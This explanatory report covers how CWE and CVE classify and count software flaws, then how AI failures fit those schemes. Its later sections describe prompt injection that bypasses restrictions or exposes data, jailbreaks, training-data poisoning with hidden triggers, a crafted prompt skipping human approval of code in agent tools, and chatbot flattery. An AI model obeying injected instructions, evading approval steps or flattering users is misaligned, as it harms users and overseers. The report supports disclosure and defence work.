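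*The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) uses a Unix function called umask() to show how MITRE placed entries. Programmers give umask() a number that specifies which permissions new files should *not* have, and they confuse it with chmod(), a related function that takes a number for the permissions a file *should* have. The original entry had the uninformative name "Often Misused: umask()" and was in a general category for misused arguments.

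To find a better place for the umask() entry, MITRE's team first labeled it a Variant, because it concerns one operating system and one language. They then separated the mistake, passing the wrong number to umask(), from its result, files with insecure permissions. They removed umask() from the description of the mistake, which left "the programmer invokes a function with an incorrectly specified argument". This matched an existing entry, CWE-687, which became the parent.

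CWE-687 was labeled a Variant, although Christey thought it was arguably a Base or a Class because it isn't specific to any language. He acknowledges that the levels had no formal definitions and that the process of abstraction was informal. The most abstract type of weakness was the Class in MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2018), but it is the Pillar in the 2026 edition.

### Several arrangements of the same entries

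Early drafts of CWE arranged weaknesses in a single tree, which many people had built in turn. Users had trouble finding the right entry, and the maintainers sometimes added a weakness that was already listed. For example, a developer who opened the category "Web Problems" would find an obscure attack on web traffic but not cross-site scripting, the best-known web problem.

MITRE responded with views, which are different ways of selecting and arranging the same entries. The Development view follows concepts familiar to programmers and borrows from Landwehr's genesis and location. The Research view arranges weaknesses by behavior and resource, and largely ignores where a mistake appears in the code and when it got there. According to MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, the Development view has about 400 weaknesses in two layers, while the Research view has every weakness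 in a deep tree under ten Pillars. A user who thinks in terms of "file handling" can find the same entry as one who thinks in terms of "wrong references".

The stricter arrangement also helped with maintenance. CWE-132 and CWE-170 both described a failure to mark the end of a piece of text correctly, but they were in separate parts of the old tree. When Christey and his colleagues arranged entries by behavior and resource, the two appeared together and were obviously duplicates.

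A category groups weaknesses that have something in common, such as a web setting, but unlike a Pillar, it does not name a mistake, however broad. People kept confusing categories with Classes, so MITRE renamed them "groupings" in CWE 5.0, which came out in October 2026 with 956 weaknesses among its 1,477 entries, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

CWE has two further structures for flaws that involve several weaknesses. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example, a program might calculate how much memory it needs, get a number too large for the computer to store correctly, and so reserve too little space and write past the end of it. MITRE calls the calculation error "primary" and the out-of-bounds write "resultant". MITRE notes that one code scanner may report the first and another the second, and that both are right even though they give different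 CWE numbers for different lines of code.

A composite requires several weaknesses to be present at once. The classic example is CWE-61, Unix symbolic link following, which is closely related to the xterm flaw. MITRE's *CWE-61* lists four components: predictable names, a race between two programs, a name that no longer leads to the right object, and wrong permissions. These are much the same things that the programmer, the designer and the administrator blamed. A composite lets CWE record that each of them was describing part of the same flaw, and that removing one component would eliminate or sharply reduce the risk.

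Some entries still fit in more than one place. In Java, an object's finalize() method, which cleans up after the object, should also call the cleanup method of the object's parent type. In 2008, CWE filed the failure to do this under both "Failure to Follow Specification" and "Improper Resource Shutdown or Release". Christey thought it might be a composite of the two or a chain from the first to the second, and left it under both. CWE therefore accepts that Bishop and Bailey's problem exists and tries to make it manageable.

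### Which entries may label a real vulnerability

An analyst who adds a CWE number to a CVE record is supposed to identify the root cause. MITRE illustrates this with a made-up report in which an "Insecure Direct Object Reference" lets an unauthenticated attacker read sensitive data and execute commands with full administrator rights. The administrator rights are an impact, and "unauthenticated" describes the attacker's starting position. Only "Insecure Direct Object Reference" describes a weakness, which is that the product lets users reach an item by its internal name. An analyst who focuses on "unauthenticated" may choose an entry about missing logins, which could be wrong.

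MITRE asks analysts to use Base and Variant entries whenever possible, and a Class only if nothing narrower is accurate. Each entry has a label showing whether analysts may use it for real vulnerabilities. MITRE prohibits using views and categories this way because they are not themselves weaknesses. For example, nobody can tell what to fix from a record that lists only the category "Web Problems".

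Use of some entries is discouraged even though they describe genuine weaknesses. For example, CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", fits any product that fails to check what it receives. According to a copy of MITRE's note on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, people commonly misuse this entry in reports with little information when a narrower one would fit, and it is not useful for analyzing trends. The entry is accurate so often that it conveys little, and "deception" could easily become the same kind of label in a list of model failures.

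CWE-61 is allowed, but with a warning that it is "attack-oriented in nature". MITRE advises analysts to work out which of CWE-61's components is at fault. For example, a product may use predictable file names on purpose but mistakenly create those files in a directory that anyone can change.

### The Bugs Framework

Irena Bojanova, a computer scientist at NIST, wants to replace this flexibility with formal rules. She argues in *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024) that CWE entries overlap, leave gaps and mix causes with consequences.

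CWE's own records support all three complaints. MITRE added an "Overlaps" relationship in CWE 5.0 for entries that cover some of the same weaknesses, although it describes such cases as uncommon. Christey found a gap where the closest parent of a Variant about one Java setting was a very abstract Class, with no Base between them. NIST files Heartbleed under "Out-of-bounds Read", which describes the consequence rather than the cause. The server read beyond the buffer only because a length check was missing.

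The Bugs Framework describes every weakness as a cause, an operation and a consequence. The cause is either a bug, meaning that the operation itself is missing or wrong, or a fault, meaning that the operation receives something wrong to work on. The consequence of one weakness can be the cause of the next. In simplified form, Heartbleed has two steps:

1. The check is missing (cause) when the program should verify the message's length (operation), so a false length gets through (consequence).
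2. The false length (cause) is used when the program reads memory (operation), so it reads too far and exposes secrets (consequence).

Only the first step in a chain contains a bug, so programmers should fix it there. When an attack requires several vulnerabilities to converge, NIST's *BF Vulnerability Specification Model* concludes that programmers must fix the bug in at least one of the chains.

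The framework avoids overlaps by sorting bugs and faults according to operation. NIST describes its classes as "orthogonal", meaning that each operation belongs to only one class. The framework also has a formal language with rules for causation and propagation, so a computer can reject a description in which one step does not lead to the next. Bojanova calls the framework the "Periodic Table of Bugs". In 1999, Mann and Christey thought their field was not ready for a classification like Mendeleev's.

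A complete description of this kind requires detailed knowledge of the flaw. Published reports often lack those details, as Christey found while compiling PLOVER, and a company that has just repaired a flaw may have good reasons not to publish more. CWE can still provide an approximate label in such cases. It can also group web problems together for web developers without first establishing precise boundaries for the group.

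CWE's other advantage is that people already use it. The National Vulnerability Database has attached CWE labels to more than 200,000 CVE records (Bojanova, 2026). Even a change of format takes a lot of work at this scale. MITRE made major changes to 1,179 entries for CWE 5.0 and still publishes a parallel edition for tools that can't read the new format. A replacement for the whole list would have to offer a great deal to justify the disruption.

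The two approaches can work together. Bojanova hopes to make the framework the standard for specifying vulnerabilities, but her plan for the National Vulnerability Database keeps the CWE labels and derives them from the framework's rules. She also belongs to a working group that helped MITRE write a new hardware entry for CWE 5.0. CWE itself has become somewhat more formal, adding a field for each entry's dimensions and a way to record which dimension two entries differ on. The framework is better for describing a flaw that has been fully diagnosed, but researchers who are still collecting failures they only partly understand need a list that accepts such failures.

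### What the levels are good for

Different users need types of different breadth. A programmer repairing a product needs a narrow type, a Base or a Variant. A government deciding whether to promote safer programming languages needs to compare memory errors as a whole with injection, and the difference between two kinds of buffer error hardly matters. MITRE lists both uses, feedback to developers and trend analysis, among its reasons for identifying root causes.

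The best-known product of this work is an annual ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The 2025 ranking is based on 39,080 CVE records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Cross-site scripting came first and SQL injection second, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), and buffer overflows were among the additions.

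Any such ranking depends on how broad its types are. Suppose a year's records include 900 buffer overflows and 500 SQL injections. If buffer overflow is a single type, it ranks first. If analysts split it into three narrower types with 300 records each, SQL injection ranks first, even though the records are the same. Because CWE records the parent of each entry, anyone who wants the broader comparison can add the three types back together, as long as they don't count a record twice when its type has two parents. Splitting a broad type afterward is much harder, because if all 900 records were labeled only "buffer overflow", someone would have to reread every report to divide them.

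## What has been disputed about the software lists since they were adopted?

The question of how broad an entry should be applies to CVE as well as CWE. Even particular flaws can be hard to count, because one report can describe a mistake, its consequence and a second mistake nearby, and ten products can contain the same faulty code.

### One identifier or several?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) settle most of these cases: they call for separate identifiers when two flaws are "independently fixable", meaning that a developer can repair one and leave the other in place. Conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination count as one vulnerability. The rules give the example of a buffer overflow that occurs only when a calculated number is too large to store. CWE would record this as a chain of two weaknesses, but it gets a single CVE identifier.

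Suppose a researcher reports three problems in a free library for opening image files. First, the library multiplies an image's width by its height and can get a number too large to store. Second, when that happens, it reserves too little memory and writes past the end. Third, a different part of the code reads past the end of the image's caption. Correcting the multiplication also stops the bad write, so the first two problems are one vulnerability and the third is another. Three photo apps contain the library's code, and they share its two identifiers. A fourth app has the same multiplication mistake and bad write, but it gets its own identifier because its image code was written from scratch. The total is three identifiers, whereas counting every problem in every app would give 11.

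Authorities are often unsure of the facts, and the rules have a default for each kind of doubt. If an authority can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable, it should assign one identifier, which leaves two flaws sharing it if the guess is wrong. If it can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code, it should assign two, which produces duplicates if they do.

Under MITRE's 2001 rules, two missing length checks in different parts of a program would have shared one CVE identifier, but today they should get two. The CVE Program does not apply new rules to old records, so a chart of CVE entries since 1999 combines entries counted under different rules.

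The rules have also settled the argument from 2002 over online services. An authority may not refuse an identifier solely because the product is a cloud service, and a tag marks records about products that exist only as cloud services.

### Vendors, curl and the Linux kernel

The numbering authority for a product is often the company that makes it. The company knows the code best, but it may prefer a short list of flaws. Under the CVE Program's "right of first refusal", anyone who wants an identifier must first request it from the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the maker. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another authority to assign the identifier. If the flaw is secret, the researcher must use a dispute procedure instead.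 A researcher whose report the maker has dismissed may therefore conclude that publishing it is the quicker way to get an identifier.

Software maintainers have complained about identifiers for flaws they don't consider real. In August 2023 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data, learned that somebody had obtained CVE-2020-19909 without consulting the project, for a bug its developers had fixed in 2019. The bug concerned an option that sets how many seconds curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplied the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and the result could be too large to store. On a system that uses 32 bits for such numbers, a user would have had to set a wait of more than about 25 days to trigger the bug, and curl would then have retried at the wrong time.

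The National Vulnerability Database nevertheless scored the bug 9.8 out of 10. Stenberg replied in a blog post, *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), that it was an ordinary bug and not a security problem. MITRE kept the entry but marked it as disputed, and the database lowered the score to 3.3. The current rules require every disputed record to include an explanation, which members of the program must show wherever they display the record. This is a reasonable compromise because an administrator whose scanner reports the number can find out why the maintainers object, which would be harder if MITRE had deleted the entry.

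Curl became a numbering authority in January 2024 and so gained the first say over later reports. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, took on the same role a month later but assigned far more identifiers. They explain in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often in ways that are not evident when somebody fixes it. As a precaution, they therefore assign a number to any bug fix they identify as a candidate. They issued thousands within a year. Companies that have to review every CVE entry for software they run had much more to read, much of it about parts of the kernel they did not use. The kernel team holds that only users can know which entries apply to them, and that they should install complete updates anyway.

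Both projects can find support in the CVE Program's 2024 rules. Stenberg's objection matches the rule that behavior without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The kernel team's practice is closer to the rule that an authority should assign an identifier when it cannot reach a clear decision, so that people can discuss the issue. Because authorities use this discretion so differently, a buyer who compares the kernel with a rival product by CVE count is largely comparing assignment policies.

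### Severity scores

The curl bug's first score was higher than Heartbleed's, which is 7.5 under version 3 of CVSS. The arithmetic shows how this could happen. The scorer rates the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, which count as 0, 0.22 and 0.56. For most flaws the formula in version 3.1 is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

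Exploitability depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw, and is 3.89 if anyone can attack over a network without an account, special conditions or a victim's help. Heartbleed leaks secrets but doesn't change data or stop the server, so C is 0.56 and the others are 0. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and adding exploitability gives 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. For curl, the scorer assumed the worst on every point, so the impact was 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87, and the total of 9.76 rounded up to 9.8. The formula worked as designed both times, but the inputs for curl were wrong.

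Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set out the main criticism in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). Organizations use the score to decide what to repair first, but it measures technical severity when they need a measure of risk. A severe flaw in a machine that nobody can reach may matter less than a moderate one that criminals are exploiting. Spring and colleagues also objected that nobody had justified the formula, including constants such as 6.42.

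FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, agrees that the basic score measures severity and not risk, but replies that users are supposed to adjust it for current threats and their own circumstances. Version 4, from 2023, labels each score to show whether anyone has done so, and replaces the formula with a ranking based on experts' comparisons. CVSS is designed to be adjusted this way, but a busy administrator with a thousand entries is likely to sort them by the ready-made score.

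US policy has since moved toward the critics' position. CISA's June 2026 binding directive tells federal agencies to base patching deadlines on several factors, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Some lower-risk flaws can wait for a major upgrade, while the most dangerous may need action within days.

### Who pays for the list, and who controls it

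MITRE operates CVE under a contract with CISA, the program's only federal sponsor. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the funding was about to run out. CISA extended the contract within hours, by 11 months according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. A CISA official quoted by Nextgov/FCW blamed a "brief renewal delay" on a contracting review and said operations had continued without disruption. A year later Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose branch at CISA helps oversee CVE, said funding "has never been an issue", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The money may have been there all along, with only the paperwork late, but the organizations that depended on the list could not have known that in April 2025.

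Despite the reprieve, many experts criticized the program as a single point of failure, according to *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). Several alternatives appeared or gained attention. Members of the CVE board announced a non-profit that could take over the program (*CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’*, Security Boulevard, 2025). Luxembourg's national computer security center, CIRCL, started GCVE, a scheme in which participating organizations issue numbers without a central body allocating them. *CVE at a Crossroads*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a successor that many governments would fund and govern. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the EU's own vulnerability database, but the database relies on CVE identifiers. ENISA has also gained influence inside the CVE program, becoming a numbering authority in 2024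 and a Root in November 2025, and it now wants the same top-level status as CISA and MITRE.

CISA argued in September 2025 that it should keep control because private organizations face conflicts of interest and may put shareholders ahead of national security. This argument is weaker against the board members' proposal, since a non-profit has no shareholders. But a non-profit that depended on donations from software vendors would have a similar conflict of interest.

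In 2026 two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, tried to put CVE into federal law through an amendment to the annual defense bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, analyzed the text for the security company runZero (2026). The amendment would make CISA the program's operating authority instead of its sponsor. It would also replace the current board, which has 21 full members and three liaisons, with one of at most 15 members. CISA's director would appoint everyone without a permanent seat and could remove members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. Money for the program would not expire at the end of a fiscal year, and CISA and NIST would have to write a ten-year modernization plan.

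Beardsley liked the idea of a board with enough authority to demand better records. He worried, though, that other countries would start their own numbering systems if CVE became an explicit function of the US government, which would bring back the incompatible names that CVE was created to replace. He also thought that ten years was too slow for problems such as the volume of flaws found by AI. Cerkovnik welcomed legal recognition but warned against locking in details such as who may serve on the board, because the program may soon need people with AI expertise.

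The House has not voted on the amendment. runZero reports that the Rules Committee approved it as part of a package on June 29, but the House rejected the rule for debating the whole bill the next day. According to Nextgov/FCW, the committee did not select the amendment for the floor, so it received no vote in July either.

### More flaws than analysts can describe

The program grew from 24 numbering authorities in 2016 to 502 by the end of March 2026 and more than 530 by August. The number of entries has grown faster than many specialists expected. In February 2026, FIRST forecast about 50,000 new entries for the year, slightly more than the 48,171 of 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports that the total had passed 67,000 by September 18.

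This affected the National Vulnerability Database first. Until April 15, 2026, NIST aimed to analyze every CVE record and add details such as severity scores. It still lists every entry, but according to The Hacker News (2026) it automatically adds details only if attackers are known to exploit the flaw, the federal government uses the software, or the software is critical as defined by a presidential order. Backlogged entries from before March 2026 have no scheduled date for analysis. Users can request an analysis by email, but Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) notes that nobody knows how quickly NIST will respond.

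A flaw in a scheduling program that only small clinics use may now be listed with an identifier and little else. This partly reverses the arrangement of 2005, when NIST began supplying the details that MITRE had deliberately left out of CVE. Just Security's *NIST Can't Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* blames underinvestment by the United States in a database that thousands of organizations use to decide what to fix first. NIST may also make other changes. In August it asked the public whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

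AI is one cause of the growth. On July 30, 2026, the program held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The CVE Program's summary (2026) describes reports arriving at ten times the earlier rate or more, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Some cited files and functions that did not exist in the project. Obvious nonsense had become rarer, but participants still received long, well-written reports of nonexistent flaws, which take longer to dismiss. Volunteer maintainers in particular said that automation had saved them little manual work. The organizers treated their survey as a trial run, and people with a problem were probably more likely to attend, so the figures are better evidence of what kinds of strain exist than of how common they are.

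Several speakers at the forum thought the alarm was exaggerated. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that CVE exists to name flaws, and that a longer list can mean people are finding and documenting more of the flaws that were already there. Only a small fraction of entries call for urgent action. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One reported that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no changes by a person, and said engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. If fixes become that easy everywhere, the length of the list will matter less, but the volunteers who maintain free software don't yet have Capital One's staff or tools.

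AI also affects how entries are scored and classified. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that models tend to inflate severity when asked directly for a score and do better when they assess each CVSS attribute against its definition. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models are better at recognizing vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE entry, and may pick the wrong entry within the right family. He acknowledged that some of the CWE labels in his test data, which came from the National Vulnerability Database, may be wrong.

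The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program, but a more limited experiment was already under way. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's products, for an initial term of six months. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence. The company may not assign an identifier if the supplier is itself a numbering authority. Otherwise, it must first give the supplier 72 hours to have another authority assign one. The company should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers don't want one.

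The pilot sets a stricter standard than the kernel team's. If an attack works only on an unsupported installation or one with no meaningful relevance to security in practice, the AI company should not assign an identifier. This would keep many theoretical flaws off the list, but the finder would have to judge how strangers use a product. When the board discussed the pilot on August 19, it reaffirmed that the existing rules still apply and asked a small group to review concerns about scope, duplicate findings and who gets the credit, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). Experts also have doubts about Gold Eagle, a separate US government effort to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that they consider the government's promises overblown but think the effort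 could help organizations decide what to patch.

### What counts as a good record

In September 2026 CISA published *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, a plan for shifting the program's focus from growth to quality. It divides quality into governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often authorities have to correct records after publication. Mascellino notes that CISA set no targets or deadlines for these measures.

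The critics interviewed in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly shared the goal. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in a quality era when he saw better data and better decisions. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck objected that many of the proposed measures could already be calculated, but nobody publishes them. She also wanted reasons for choosing them other than ease of measurement.

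Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, said that a large and growing share of new records contain no machine-readable software identifier. Without one, a program cannot reliably match a flaw to the products on a company's network, so somebody has to do it by hand. Alrich's group promotes one such identifier, so he has an interest in the question, but participants in the July forum also complained about poor matching between flaws and products. The problem gets worse as NIST adds details to fewer entries.

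The CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, still in draft, offers a better starting point than CISA's four headings. The group starts with the tasks people use CVE data for, works out what information each task requires and how that information can be wrong, and defines a measure for each kind of error. Under this approach, a missing product identifier is a defect because without it someone can't find out whether a flaw affects them.

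### Running a shared list

These disputes were mostly about the judgments people attach to a name, such as whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and which products it affects, rather than the value of having a common name. Stenberg could attack CVE-2020-19909 in public because everyone knew which bug he meant, and Europe built a separate database without giving up CVE numbers. Anyone who starts a shared list would do well to record which person or organization made each judgment, and to store the judgments separately from the identifier so that correcting a wrong score doesn't disrupt everything that refers to the entry.

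Deciding who should make the judgments is harder. The maker of a product usually has the best information about it but also the strongest interest in the result, while an outsider may have neither. CVE lets the maker decide first, within a time limit, and allows appeals. The conflict would be sharper for a list of AI model failures, because a few companies hold most of the information about how their models were trained. Such a list would also need people to check entries and keep them current for as long as others rely on them, and the budget may not keep up with that work as the list grows.

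## What counts as a failure when no security rule is broken?

A chatbot that praises a weak proof because the student spent a month on it doesn't harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so its flattery can't get a CVE identifier. The second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability seems broader, covering conditions or behaviors that let somebody violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Flattery is a behavior, and the developer may have a policy against it, but that policy is not a security policy.

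### AI under the CVE rules

Under the CVE Program's revised rules, a numbering authority may not base its decision to assign an identifier on the type of technology alone. The *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) summarize this as one of the main changes: "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" An authority still has to decide whether a particular AI problem affects security, and specialists disagreed about that. When the program's AI working group asked its members which cases deserved an identifier, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025).

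The group published guidance on February 18, 2025, after comments from its counterpart at CWE. Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, an article for the security company Zafran, describes the group's early conclusions about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. An injection that only gets past a filter generally should not receive an identifier, but one that exposes personal data or triggers a hidden function can. This fits the program's general rule that evading detection is not a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to.

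By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products that contain AI. It focuses on prompt injection and on bugs in how programs load model files. CVE Program minutes from that month record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

A month later, OpenAI, which is a numbering authority, made the same distinction for its own products. Its policy of November 20 (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. OpenAI also generally won't reserve identifiers for problems on its own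 servers, so a flaw in ChatGPT may not get one even when it is clearly a security flaw.

Other companies have similar policies, if they have any. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no channel for reports, and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Where policies dealt with AI, they accepted reports defined by a security goal 91% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 incidents involving these companies in the AI Incident Database, and most concerned the content of a model's output. The public therefore mostly hears about the kinds of failure that companies are least willing to accept as vulnerability reports.

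### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

The fullest defense of this line is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which compares a model to a database under SQL injection. The database answers the attacker's query as designed, and the mistake is in the application that passed the query along. NVIDIA argues that a model given a hostile prompt is likewise only doing inference (computing an output from an input), and that the application should have restricted who could send prompts or watched for hostile ones.

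NVIDIA proposes two questions for any suggested CVE entry about a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or fool it, so an identifier would only repeat that models are open to known kinds of attack. The exception is poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned model is a distinct file that people can identify and stop using, so it may deserve an entry. CVE's rules also allow entries for products that someone has modified to be malicious. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security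 company Palo Alto Networks, calls for systems that share vulnerability information to cover poisoned models more fully.

NVIDIA's argument is weakest where it assumes that a model works "as designed" whenever it applies its trained parameters. By that standard, it is hard to see how an unpoisoned model could fail at all. OpenSSL also carried out the instructions its programmers had written, but Heartbleed was still a flaw because those instructions differed from what the programmers wanted. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to refuse requests for a stranger's home address and a clever prompt obtains one, the model has failed to do what its developer wanted.

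The uniqueness test is also stricter for models than for other software. Buffer overflows are a known problem in many programs, yet each affected program can still get an identifier. Suppose one model recites a private address from its training data while another, trained without that page, does not. With an identifier, users of the first model would know to switch to a corrected version. NVIDIA is right, though, about attacks that work on any model, because an entry that applies to every model doesn't help anyone choose or repair a product.

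Piao and colleagues describe an alternative that ignores the mechanism. On this view, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This would bring some model failures into CVE, but only those that end in a security breach.

CVE identifiers have been assigned unevenly to failures in AI systems. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares two cases from 2019. The security company Proofpoint got a CVE entry because outsiders could build a working copy of its model from the scores it gave out, although they would need a great many examples. Researchers also found a way around Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. The CERT Coordination Center published a note about that flaw, but it did not get a CVE identifier. In 2026 the Millie chatbot received a CVE identifier for a prompt injection that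 bypassed its restrictions and could expose restricted data, according to PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)*.

Other recent entries fit NVIDIA's pattern well. For example, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page includes a flaw in a set of Amazon tools for AI agents. A crafted prompt could skip the step where a person approves code before it runs. Users can fix this without retraining a model by installing version 0.8.5 of the tools.

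NVIDIA's position is usually sound advice for administrators who need something to install. It helps less with failures that have no attacker. NVIDIA lists bias among the inherent statistical properties that application designers should deal with, but a company that builds a tutoring service on somebody else's model can't easily write a filter that separates earned praise from flattery.

### Four AI entries in CWE

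CWE lists kinds of mistake, and it might have been expected to go further than CVE. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category in the April 2026 edition (4.20), has four entries:

| Entry | What the product gets wrong |
|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It recognizes images, sounds or other complex data automatically, but mishandles inputs that somebody has altered to fool it |
| CWE-1426 | It does not properly check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy |
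| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts in such a way that the model can't tell a user's text from the developer's instructions |
| CWE-1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs |

The other 13 weaknesses that MITRE lists for AI products are common in all kinds of software. "Excessive agency", a popular term for giving an AI agent too much power, appears there as another name for CWE-250, running a program with more privileges than it needs.

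CWE-1434 comes closest to a behavior failure, because it concerns the rate of bad outputs. For example, many models have a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and a high value can make the text incoherent. But the entry gives no figure for an unacceptable rate, and the weakness it describes is the setting, so it does not apply to a model that invents court cases at every setting. In CWE-1426, the standard for outputs includes the product's own content policy as well as its security policy, so CWE already uses a standard other than security, although the mistake recorded is still a missing check.

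MITRE acknowledges that as of this edition it is "still difficult" to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. The name "prompt injection", for example, describes what an attacker does, so MITRE had to work out what the product had done wrong before it could write CWE-1427. MITRE also notes that CWE mostly describes insecure behavior, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. In principle, CWE therefore does not exclude learned behavior, provided that the behavior is insecure.

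### Counting AI flaws with the existing lists

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 by whether and how they concerned AI. Roughly 2,000 entries, or 1.57%, did. About 1,340 of these were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain, which includes the software used to build and run models. The remaining 670 or so, 0.52% of the total, involved attacks on AI itself, and he matched them to a NIST taxonomy of such attacks. Some of the taxonomy's categories had few entries, and Maugeri called for more research on them. He also called for more detailed reports, since a short CVE description often gives a classifier little information. The small share of AI entries does not show that models rarely fail, because CVE lists only security vulnerabilities.

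*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) examined applications built on System One models, which return a structured answer with a probability attached, such as a choice from a fixed set of options, instead of free text. Programs use these answers to decide, for instance, whether a command may run. The first such model, Jev, came out on September 15, 2026. By November 26, Li and colleagues had found 523 applications on GitHub and 1,359 vulnerabilities in them, mostly without published CWE labels. They found no relevant CVE records, possibly because there had been so little time to file any.

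They therefore assigned CWE entries themselves, following MITRE's guidance on root causes, and ended up with 135 different ones. Some were too broad. CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization", covered a program whose overly permissive command list let dangerous commands skip the model's check. It also covered a program that accepted the model's approval where the rules required a person's. These mistakes need different repairs. CWE also separated mistakes that belonged together. One program did not check that the model's answer was of the right type, and another did not check that the probabilities added up to one. Both failed to validate a model's response, but they fell under separate entries, CWE-1287 and CWE-1288. Some entries also overlapped, and some reports contained too little information for any label.

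Li and colleagues replaced the 135 entries with 17 types of their own and kept the CWE labels as notes. The two main complaints need different remedies. MITRE could bring scattered entries together in a new view, like those it already has for programmers and researchers. To divide CWE-863, it would need to add narrower entries beneath it.

One of their examples supports NVIDIA's view. A user asked a smart-home program to lock the front door, and the model correctly chose the option whose description included locking. But that option was called "turn off", which the program translated into "unlock" for door locks, so the door opened. The study can't show how often models are at fault, because Li and colleagues kept only reports with evidence of a concrete security weakness in the code around or inside the model. A report of a model misjudging a request would probably not have qualified.

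### Judging a model by its stated purpose

Cattell and colleagues replace the security test with the concept of a *flaw*, which they define as unexpected model behavior outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The intent is the model's purpose, including its expected performance. The scope is the range of uses the developer considers valid, along with known limitations. The developer states both in a model card, a document published with the model.

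A good statement of intent can be precise. In one published example, a developer states that its malware detector will wrongly flag no more than 0.001 of harmless files for any customer with over 100 computers. Suppose such a customer scans 10,000 harmless files. Eight false alarms would be a rate of 0.0008, which the developer has already told the customer to expect. Thirty would be 0.003, three times the limit, and the customer could report a flaw. Checking a model against a stated limit works better than a CVE-style test, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes.

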